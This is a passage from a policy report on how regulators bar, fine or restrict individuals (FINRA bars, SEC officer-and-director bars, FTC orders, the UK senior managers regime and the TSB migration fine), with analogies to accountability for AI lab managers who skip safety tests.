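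Heightened supervision gives a firm a reason to be selective about whom it employs, because the firm pays for the supervision and takes the blame if the supervisor misses something. Since 2021, firms have also had to supervise some people this closely while an eligibility application or disciplinary appeal is pending, which reduces the time those people work without close supervision when cases are slow. Nobody knows how much misconduct heightened supervision prevents. The people who receive it have already persuaded both an employer and FINRA that they are safe, so a low rate of reoffending among them would be weak evidence that the supervision works.

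### How many people FINRA bars

FINRA barred 187 people in 2025 and suspended 235. The earlier figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| Year | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 187 | 235 |

FINRA issued about three bars for every 10,000 registered people in 2025. Bars have held steady since 2023, while suspensions fell by a third in 2025, if FINRA counted the same way in both years.

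The total number of cases has fallen much further over the past decade. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted more than 1,300 disciplinary actions in 2015, 552 in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's own total for 2024 is higher, at 730, partly because it includes minor rule violations and cases handled for stock exchanges. Another law firm, CSG Law, found a similar drop in 2025 but a 27% rise in cases against small firms, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). FINRA disputed CSG Law's figures for the longer trend but agreed that cases against small firms had increased.

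These counts don't show whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is catching a smaller share of violators. If FINRA is catching a smaller share, deterrence has weakened even though the formal penalties are the same.

### Dismissal and rehiring

Whether bars work is hard to tell from these records. Barred brokers drop out of the brokerage data, and because FINRA bars serious offenders, comparing them with other brokers would be misleading. The best studies look at related events, such as dismissals and deleted records, and most can't isolate the effect of a bar.

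In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied how employers respond to misconduct, using a database they built from the BrokerCheck records of 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 (PLANADVISER, *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*). Their definition of misconduct included regulatory sanctions, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing and customer disputes that ended in a payment. Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share exceeded 15%. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

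Employers punished misconduct. About 48% of advisers left their firm within a year of it, compared with 19% of other advisers in a typical year. But 44% of those who left after misconduct had a new job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% among other advisers who left. So of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 52 were still at their firm a year later, 21 had moved to another firm, and 27 were out of the industry, some of whom would have left anyway.

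Egan and colleagues also found that the firms that hired these advisers already employed more people with misconduct records and paid less. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education, and at firms that served ordinary households. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't check an adviser's record. Dismissal may therefore move a dishonest adviser from a firm that misconduct would hurt to one more willing to tolerate it, but a bar prevents that move within brokerage.

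The strongest support for bars in this study is that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. But only roughly 0.6% of advisers in the data committed misconduct in a given year, so the rate for past offenders was about 3%. Barring 100 past offenders for a year would prevent three offences at most, and most of those barred would have done nothing wrong that year. A bar is easier to justify when a person's conduct predicts a much higher rate of misconduct, or when a single offence in the job could do enormous harm.

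### Moving to insurance

Some people who leave brokerage continue to give financial advice under another regulator. In the United States, state insurance departments license people who sell products such as annuities, which compete with the investments that brokers sell. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) matched records from different regulators to follow these "wandering" advisers. A little over a third of people who left brokerage were still registered with at least one other regulator. Advisers were more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those with serious misconduct on their records disproportionately ended up in insurance. They were also more likely than other wandering advisers to commit misconduct again.

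A later study by the same team, *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025), comes closer to testing exclusion. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules to put pressure on brokers with bad records and the firms that employed them. One would let FINRA require firms with unusually many such brokers to set money aside. The study found that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's system before the rules took effect. But 98% of those brokers are currently registered to sell insurance, and people who had committed misconduct as brokers continued to commit it at unusually high rates in their new field.

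The 98% figure probably overstates how many people found a new occupation, since many brokers already hold an insurance licence. These brokers also left under pressure and were not barred. A state insurance department might refuse a licence to someone whom FINRA had barred for theft, so a smaller share of barred brokers could move into insurance. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that pushing people out of one regulated business can move them into another.

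Displacement of this kind weakens deterrence as well as incapacitation, because people have less to fear from a bar when they can get a good job elsewhere. An industry bar is therefore weak if the most similar industry has weak rules.

### Erasing the record

Some brokers get allegations deleted from BrokerCheck, a process called expungement. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, identified 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the misconduct allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

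Brokers who had an allegation expunged were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If the expunged allegations had been baseless, these brokers should have behaved about as well as everyone else. Arbitrators were evidently deleting information that would have helped customers and employers.

That comparison does not show that expungement itself made anyone behave worse. To test this, Honigsberg and Jacob used FINRA's random assignment of arbitrators. Some arbitrators are more generous than others, so two brokers with similar requests could get different results by luck. Brokers who won expungement were more likely to reoffend and had better long-term careers than those who were refused.

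This is good evidence that a public record reduces misconduct. The record could deter brokers, since one with a visible blemish has more reason to avoid another, or incapacitate them, since wary customers and employers give them fewer chances to offend. The study can't fully separate these two effects. Its result also applies mainly to borderline requests, where the choice of arbitrator mattered, and is weaker evidence about brokers whose guilt or innocence was obvious.

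FINRA tightened the process in 2023, so the 84% approval rate predates the change. When a broker files a request separately from a customer's claim, three specially qualified arbitrators must now unanimously approve it.

### Influence on co-workers

The studies of repeat offending count only the violations a person commits directly. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, asked whether misconduct also spreads to colleagues. Dishonest people may seek each other out, so a cluster of offenders in one office is weak evidence of influence. To avoid this problem, Dimmock and colleagues studied mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new co-workers they had not chosen. They compared branches of the same firm, because a merger might bring people with misconduct records to one branch and people with clean records to another.

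Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct when their new co-workers had a history of it. *Team Building and Teamwork*, a summary for managers from the American Association for Physician Leadership, puts the increase at 37%. It also reports a "social multiplier" of 1.59, meaning each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues on average.

This raises the value of removing an offender. In the earlier example, a five-year bar on the manager who skipped safety tests prevented one violation, but with the same multiplier it would prevent about 1.6. However, the merger evidence covers the arrival of a bad colleague, and removing that colleague may not undo habits that others have already picked up. An offender who is dismissed and then rehired elsewhere could also spread misconduct to new colleagues, while a bar that kept the person out of similar work would prevent this.

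### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

FINRA can also expel a whole firm. Alpine Securities, the Salt Lake City brokerage that tried to hire the disqualified salesperson, has been fighting that power in court since 2022. FINRA (2022) accused Alpine of, among other things, charging customers $5,000 a month for having an account. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds, traded without authorization and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered its expulsion, more than $2.3 million in restitution and an immediate stop to the conduct, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

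Alpine stayed in business while it appealed. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel it, after determining that the firm had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and collected over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., blocked FINRA's fast expulsion of Alpine in November 2024. The court held that FINRA could not expel the firm this way until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out, according to *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, a commentary by the law firm Stradley Ronon. The ruling rests on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency supervises it. Review after the expulsion would come too late, since the firm might no longer exist. The court let the proceeding continue.

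FINRA then changed its rules so that expulsions of firms wait for SEC review. FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member* describes how the SEC has already applied the change to an online crowdfunding business. A bar on an individual can still take effect while the SEC considers an appeal, although the person may ask the SEC to suspend it.

In March 2025, FINRA's appeal council upheld Alpine's expulsion in the original case but put it on hold pending SEC review, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). The council also cut the restitution to $802,678, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's constitutional challenge in June 2025, and the dispute returned to a lower court.

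FINRA won there on 23 April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit, holding that FINRA is a private organization under adequate SEC supervision. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine's lawyer announced an appeal. The SEC's separate review of the expulsion was also unfinished in June 2026, when the docket, SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471*, listed only scheduling orders and extensions. The expulsion had still not taken effect more than four years after the panel ordered it.

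Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told Financial Planning that SEC review is "symbolic at best" because the agency relies on a record that FINRA compiled. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in a brief for another case that FINRA is really a government agency. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which two brokerages and a former chief executive seek to stop a pending disciplinary case. They complain that a public accusation from FINRA can cut off a firm's access to the market before any SEC review.

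Courts also haven't settled whether the people FINRA accuses have a right to a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. Judge Howell decided that only an appeals court could hear Alpine's jury-trial argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The Supreme Court relied heavily on the fact that fines are meant to punish. If courts extend that reasoning to FINRA, bars might survive more easily than fines, because the SEC defends bars as protection for investors.

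## Executives under SEC bars and FTC orders

Company executives need no licence, so no regulator can end their careers by cancelling a registration, as FINRA can with brokers. US authorities restrict executives individually, after a violation. The SEC can ask a court to ban someone from running public companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can obtain an order that bars an executive from a line of business or imposes duties on them in later jobs.

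### The officer-and-director bar

In 1990, Congress amended the two main securities statutes to let federal judges bar a person who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of any company that must file reports with the SEC. The bar can last for a set term or for life, and the judge can attach conditions. Under either statute, the person must have committed the violation intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly. The SEC can fine people for some negligent misstatements, but a judge can't impose this bar for negligence.

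The person's conduct must also demonstrate "unfitness" to serve. The 1990 law required "substantial unfitness", but Congress removed "substantial" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A federal appeals court in New York concluded in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Bankosky* (2013) that Congress wanted to make bars easier to obtain. *Rule 10B-5 and the "Unfitness" Question*, a law review article, explains that the 2002 act also lets the SEC impose the bar in its own cease-and-desist proceedings.

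Neither provision defines unfitness. Courts usually begin with six factors from *SEC v. Patel*, a 1995 case:

- how egregious the violation was
- whether the person is a repeat offender
- what position the person held at the time
- how far the person acted knowingly or intentionally
- how much the person stood to gain
- how likely the person is to do it again

Judges have wide discretion and don't have to apply every factor. In *Patel*, the appeals court overturned a lifetime bar on a drug company's founder because the trial judge had not adequately explained why the founder was likely to reoffend. It suggested that judges first consider whether a shorter or industry-specific bar would be enough. A judge could therefore limit a bar to AI companies.

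Bankosky, who traded on inside knowledge of a drug company's deal negotiations, received a ten-year bar. According to the Second Circuit, the trial judge's reasons included Bankosky's misleading testimony to the SEC and his personal stake in the trades. The judge also saw no assurance that he would behave better in future, because he still denied doing anything wrong. That reasoning encourages people to admit fault early, but it can also penalize them for defending themselves. Five and ten years are common terms, and judges generally reserve lifetime bars for the worst cases.

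### What a barred executive can still do

An officer-and-director bar is much less restrictive than a FINRA bar. A barred executive can still own shares, do research, write code or give advice, even at a public company. A barred chief executive can comply by becoming a researcher, but not by doing the same job under a new title, because SEC rules define an officer partly by what the person does.

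The bar would hardly affect the manager who skipped the safety test, because a manager below officer rank could keep the same job. The five-year industry bar in the earlier example cost that manager $10 million, while this one would only prevent promotion to the top jobs.

A bigger gap is that SEC bars do not cover most private companies. A few have so many shareholders that they must report to the SEC, which brings them within the bar. OpenAI and Anthropic both became leading AI developers while they were private, and a barred founder could have run either of them.

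An injunction, a court order not to break securities law again, partly closes this gap. The SEC usually seeks one as well. Milbank's *What Remedies Under New Admin's SEC Could Look Like* notes that an injunction can disqualify people from several exemptions for raising money privately. A company generally loses the most widely used exemption if one of its directors or executive officers has received such an injunction within the past five years, unless the SEC grants a waiver. An AI company that needs billions of dollars from private investors would therefore hesitate to put that person in charge. The threat is weaker for a company that can pay for its research out of revenue.

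### Elizabeth Holmes

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a private company that claimed its analyzer could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The device could perform only a few of them, and Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial machines. The SEC alleged in 2018 that the company had raised more than $700 million on the false claim. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She agreed to pay $500,000, give back 18.9 million shares, give up voting control of the company and accept a ten-year officer-and-director bar, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's alert *The First Real Test* (2026).

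Because Theranos was private, the bar did not remove Holmes from her job. She remained chief executive for another three months, until prosecutors charged her with fraud. The loss of voting control probably mattered more, since it allowed others to remove her. A founder who controls an AI company through special shares might likewise lose more power by giving up voting control than by being barred.

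In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges of defrauding patients. The judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Inaccurate blood tests had put patients at risk, but the SEC's case and the convictions were both based on what Holmes told investors.

In 2016 the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories found serious deficiencies at a Theranos laboratory. To protect patients, it moved to ban Holmes from owning or running any laboratory for two years. Theranos settled in 2017 by agreeing to stay out of the laboratory business for two years. The ban would have applied to private companies and required no proof that anyone had deceived an investor. But it depended on a licensing system, which AI laboratories do not have.

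### Elon Musk

In August 2018 Elon Musk, then chairman and chief executive of Tesla, announced on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take the company private at $420 a share. The SEC sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not agreed the key terms with any investor, and asked for an officer-and-director bar. Two days later he agreed to a settlement with lighter sanctions. He gave up the chairmanship for three years but kept his shares and remained chief executive, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million.

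Tesla also had to add two independent directors and have someone approve in advance any of Musk's written statements that could affect the share price. The approval requirement was a kind of supervised practice, limited to the activity that had caused the trouble. A court could let an AI executive keep their job but require an independent reviewer to approve any public claim they make about safety tests.

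Tesla's review of Musk's tweets proved hard to enforce. In 2019 the SEC accused Musk of contempt over an unapproved tweet about car production, and the two sides settled by listing the topics that needed approval. The agency later wrote to Tesla that two more tweets had gone out without review, but it did not return to court. Musk argued that the arrangement violated his right to free speech. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. The review was hard to enforce mainly because Tesla's reviewers worked for a company that Musk still ran. A reviewer who reported to a regulator or a court would find it easier to refuse him.

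### Albert Saniger and Nate

The SEC has applied the same law to founders who exaggerate what their AI can do. Albert Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, a private company whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases without human help. The SEC alleges in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) that he knew contract workers were entering many of the orders by hand. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, while the government puts the automation rate at "effectively zero". He allegedly restricted access to a dashboard that showed this and prioritized investors' orders so that the app would appear to work smoothly. A laboratory could conceal a failed safety test in a similar way, by limiting who can see the results and giving outside evaluators a specially prepared model.

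The SEC wants a lifetime bar against Saniger, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Even that would leave him free to found another private company. Nate dissolved in January 2023, after a news report questioned its technology and Saniger could not raise more money. The alleged fraud therefore ended for lack of funding, more than two years before the SEC sued.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges of securities fraud and wire fraud. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reports that his $250,000 bond lets him live in Spain. In June 2026 the criminal case and the SEC's civil case were both at an early stage, and the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. The civil case had moved even more slowly because the SEC had to serve the papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel expects this to be the first case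 over false AI claims to reach trial, because the companies in earlier cases settled.

### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

In all these cases, people were punished for deceiving investors, not for endangering the public. A lie about safety can also violate securities law, but the SEC must show that someone intentionally or recklessly made a false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including private shares. The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.

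Specific claims are the easiest to prosecute. "The model passed every test in our framework" is false if the manager skipped a test, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising technology company Kubient, faced charges over specific claims. According to the SEC, Kubient told investors that its AI software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, when the software had analyzed no actual data. Roberts pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

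Companies usually face less legal risk for staying silent than for lying. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that omitting information does not violate the main securities fraud rule unless it makes something else the company said misleading. A laboratory that publishes nothing about a dangerous test result may therefore escape liability, but it is at greater risk if it publishes only its good results. The SEC still brought a case against Allarity Therapeutics, a drug company, for failing to tell investors about the Food and Drug Administration's harsh criticism of its leading cancer drug, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That criticism plainly mattered to investors because the company could not sell the drug without the agency's approval.

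Investors may worry less than the public about a dangerous AI model because they can lose only what they invested. For them, a catastrophe that costs a trillion dollars is no worse than one that only bankrupts the company. A hidden safety result might be material because it would delay a launch or provoke a lawsuit, but it could still matter much less to investors than the danger matters to everyone else. The result might not affect the company's value at all if the company can legally release the model anyway.

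The SEC may also struggle to charge the person responsible. An executive who repeats a false test result to investors without knowing it is false lacks the necessary intent, while the manager who falsified it has that intent but may never have spoken to an investor. The SEC can charge people who knowingly or recklessly help others commit fraud, or who take part in a fraudulent scheme, but it would have to connect the false entry to a sale of securities. A manager who wrote "pass" only to meet an internal deadline would have a plausible defence.

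### How often the SEC obtains bars

The SEC obtained orders barring 119 people from serving as officers or directors in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, down from 124 in 2024 and 133 in 2023, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The agency justifies sanctions on individuals as a way to deter misconduct and protect against further misconduct by the same people.

Its caseload has fallen more sharply. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives totals of 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a 40% drop in two years. Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026 alone. The SEC (2026) emphasizes that two-thirds of its 235 standalone cases that year charged at least one individual. But the share was about the same in 2025,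 when the SEC filed 303 standalone cases, so the number charging individuals fell from roughly 200 to 157.

The 2026 total also includes 113 "follow-on" proceedings, up from 69, in which the SEC seeks to suspend or bar people from activities such as brokerage after a criminal conviction or court injunction. These proceedings can keep known offenders out of the securities business but do little to catch new ones.

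SEC leaders reject case counts as a measure of success and point out that a fraud case can take two years or more to build. But tips, complaints and referrals rose by nearly 19% in fiscal 2025 to a record 53,753, so the lower case count probably doesn't mean there was less to investigate.

### What happens to managers named in fraud cases

Managers whom the authorities hold responsible for fraud usually lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most had been fired. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the fraud had cost shareholders more or the company was better governed. Many also lost money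 on their own shares, paid fines or faced limits on future employment. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

Some of these people would have left anyway, because enforcement often takes years. If 15% of managers leave in an ordinary year, for example, about 56% will have gone after five years. But the many explicit firings suggest that the fraud was the main cause of the departures. Egan and colleagues found that only about half of financial advisers left their firm within a year of misconduct. The two figures cover different periods, but public accusations of fraud against senior managers also damage a company more than a typical customer dispute.

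These results describe only people who were caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after Enron, because unusual scrutiny of those companies exposed frauds already under way. If the chance of detection is one in three, a manager who would gain $4 million from a violation must expect to lose more than $12 million if caught to be deterred. The clawback and five-year industry bar in the earlier example total $14 million, which is enough. A clawback and an officer-and-director bar would not be enough unless the manager also lost a great deal in reputation or future pay.

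Less is known about whether bars prevent repeat offences. Karpoff and his co-authors measured what managers lost, not whether they reoffended, and a study of reoffending would need to compare barred executives with similar ones who were not barred. Individual cases show only that earlier discipline sometimes fails. In April 2025 a court found that Marshall Melton, whom the SEC describes as a recidivist, had defrauded investors in a supposed property development and should have told them about his disciplinary history. This suggests an easy addition to any bar: a duty to disclose it to future employers, investors and business partners, including those at private companies.

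### FTC orders that follow an executive

The FTC can act against companies that mislead or unfairly harm consumers, even if no investor was deceived. It can also act against executives who took part in the conduct or had the authority to control it. For an order governing future behaviour, it generally does not have to prove that the executive intended harm, so deliberately avoiding bad news protects an executive less than it would under securities law. The FTC could use these powers if an AI company told customers that a model had passed a safety test that nobody had run.

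The FTC's order against James Cory Rellas is the closest existing model for a safety duty that follows a person from one job to the next. Rellas ran Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. In 2020 a hacker stole the personal data of about 2.5 million customers, two years after an earlier incident alerted the company to its weak security. The FTC alleged that Drizly promised appropriate security without providing it and that Rellas failed to put a senior executive in charge of security.

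The final order, issued in January 2023, requires Rellas to set up an information security programme at any later company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. Drizly closed in 2024, so an order against the company alone would have achieved little after that.

FTC commissioner Christine Wilson supported the order against Drizly but not the one against Rellas. She argued that chief executives have to decide which of many risks deserve their attention, and that the agency should not second-guess those priorities. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and commissioner Alvaro Bedoya replied that running a large company does not excuse an executive from taking legal duties seriously. Wilson's objection is strongest when the executive had no warning. It is weaker for Rellas because of the earlier incident,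 and weaker still for a manager who knows that a test is compulsory and skips it.

An equivalent order for an AI manager could require a documented testing programme at any future laboratory where the manager decides when to release models. Society would keep the benefit of the manager's skills, and the new employer would have a reason to take testing seriously. But the programme would be only as effective as its monitoring, and the manager could avoid the duty by taking a role the order does not cover.

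The FTC's order against Scott Zuckerman goes further than an officer-and-director bar because it covers private companies and depends on the type of product rather than the person's title. His company, Support King, sold SpyFone apps that let people secretly monitor someone else's phone. The order forbids Zuckerman and the company to offer, promote, sell or advertise any surveillance app, service or business, according to the privacy blogger Dissent's *FTC Finalizes Order Banning Stalkerware Provider from Spyware Business* (2021). He must also maintain security programmes across his other businesses, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025).

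On 27 June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel or modify the order. Support King had closed, and he complained of an "excessive and unnecessary burden", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Considers Spyware Owner Request to Buck Surveillance Ban* (2025). The FTC refused in December because he had not shown that the facts or the law had changed enough to reopen the case. It also cited his failure to comply with the original order, including alleged lapses in protecting personal data in 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner's Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) reports.

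The alleged lapses came within two years of the final order, which suggests that requiring a security programme does not guarantee a good one. Each violation of an FTC order can carry a penalty of more than $50,000, but the agency has to discover it first. A simple ban is easier to check because investigators only need to find out whether the person is selling the forbidden product.

### Jury trials after *Jarkesy*

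The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* limits how agencies can punish individuals. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It tried the case before one of its own administrative law judges, without a jury. It then fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000, ordered the firm to give up about $685,000 in profits and barred him from parts of the securities industry.

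The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Jarkesy had a right to a jury trial because the SEC wanted to fine him for fraud. It gave two main reasons. Securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims that English and American courts have long tried before juries, and a civil fine is meant to punish and deter the offender rather than repay victims, so it is the kind of penalty that historically only a court of law could impose.

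If a jury finds fraud, the judge still rules on whether to impose an officer-and-director bar, because courts treat the bar as an equitable remedy, a type of order that judges have traditionally made without juries. The decision did not settle whether an agency can still impose a bar in its own proceedings when it seeks no fine. Follow-on proceedings are less open to legal challenge if they rest on a conviction, or on an injunction that a court granted after finding a violation.

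Courts haven't always accepted the SEC's argument that its bars protect investors rather than punish. In *Johnson v. SEC* (1996), a federal appeals court treated a supervisor's six-month suspension as a penalty because the SEC had based it on past misconduct and had not shown that she was still a danger. The case concerned a time limit for bringing charges, but a barred executive could use its reasoning to argue for a jury trial. An agency would have a stronger defence if it recorded why the person remained dangerous and let them apply for reinstatement.

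Whether an AI regulator needs a jury could depend as much on the type of violation as on the sanction. The Supreme Court distinguished *Jarkesy* from *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed a federal agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules were technical standards that Congress had newly authorized, with no close equivalent in older law. By that logic, a regulator might be able to fine a manager in its own tribunal for skipping a required test, but would probably need a jury to fine the same manager for recording a false pass.

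## Britain's senior managers regime and the TSB technology failure

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires a bank to name in advance the person in charge of each important part of its business, and regulators can fine or ban that person for failing in the job. The SEC and the FTC, by contrast, have to work out after a violation which executive was responsible for it.

The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial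 firms treat customers and markets. The rules have applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers in full since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

### How the regime works

Before a bank appoints a senior manager, it must satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and then get approval from one or both regulators. These roles include the chief executive, the heads of finance and technology, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications, approved 1,146 and interviewed about 5% of candidates. Firms withdrew 98 applications. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw a candidate when they expect a refusal.

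Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. The bank must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, and must assign certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing and whistleblowing, to someone on the map.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. They can delegate work, but they must carefully choose and supervise the people who do it. If something goes wrong, the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament originally passed a tougher version that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped it before it took effect.

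This duty removes much of the advantage of ignorance, because a senior manager can break the rules by failing to ask for bad news.

A much larger group of people rank below the senior managers but do work that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for the job, but the regulators don't approve them individually. About 139,000 people held such certificates in June 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025). The manager who skipped the safety test would probably belong to this group, since someone more senior would be responsible for testing as a whole.

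A firm that hires a senior manager or a certified employee must ask every relevant employer from the past six years for a reference that covers the person's conduct. This makes it harder for people to leave a bad record behind, as many dismissed US financial advisers do by moving to a less demanding firm. In a PRA survey, 85% of firms said the references they received were always or mostly good enough to judge a candidate. But firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their references, so a former employer's remark can act as an informal bar without a hearing.

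Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulators can issue a prohibition order, which bars a person who is not "fit and proper" from a particular job, a class of jobs or all regulated financial work. An order usually has no end date, though the person can apply to have it lifted. Working in breach of an order is a crime. A person can challenge an order in the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulators.

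### The TSB migration

TSB's failed technology launch in 2018 is the closest match in banking to an AI company releasing a model before it is ready. TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computer systems of its former parent, Lloyds. When Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB in 2015, it expected to save money by moving TSB to a version of its own platform by the end of 2017.

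The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, describes in detail what followed. TSB decided to move most of its systems in a single weekend, after which going back would be practically impossible. When the original date in November 2017 became unrealistic, TSB announced a new target of early 2018, almost a month before it had finished its new plan. That plan contained 15 principles for testing the platform safely, but the work soon fell behind again. In January 2018 TSB's risk team warned of problems with an April launch that would mean departing from three of the principles.

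Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, was responsible for building, testing and running the platform. It relied on 85 other suppliers, none of which had a direct contract with TSB for this work. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and these had run into problems, some caused by faults that testing had missed. TSB still did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest.

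On 5 April 2018, with some tests unfinished, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it expected to be ready. Three of the four suppliers that SABIS considered critical had sent assurances, and the fourth did so on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds. Most of these assurances mentioned tasks or tests still outstanding. Abarca did not ask for an update. On 17 April he signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum on the launch but not the letter from SABIS.

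TSB went ahead that weekend. The data moved safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, some payments went wrong, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. By the second week it had received more than 33,000 complaints, over ten times the usual number, according to Freshfields' *Lessons from the TSB IT migration on senior management responsibility*. Fraudsters used the confusion to scam customers, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK financial regulators levy nearly 50 million in fines* (2022).

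In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The Bank of England put the combined penalty at £69.5 million before a 30% discount for settling.

### The fine on Carlos Abarca

The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the launch. The Bank of England listed three things that he had failed to do:

- ensure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's ability and capacity
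- ensure that TSB obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform
- consider properly whether to investigate further before assuring the board that SABIS was ready

The PRA did not explicitly explain in its notice why it fined Abarca rather than banning him, but its findings suggest a reason. It did not find that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, or that he had been dishonest or lacked integrity. He had a clean record and cooperated with the investigation. He had also played a key part in postponing the launch in 2017, and the PRA accepted that he had always believed TSB would not go ahead until it was ready. In the terms used earlier, this looks like negligence. Regulators can also ban people for incompetence, but they would have had to show that his handling of one supplier made him unfit for future work.

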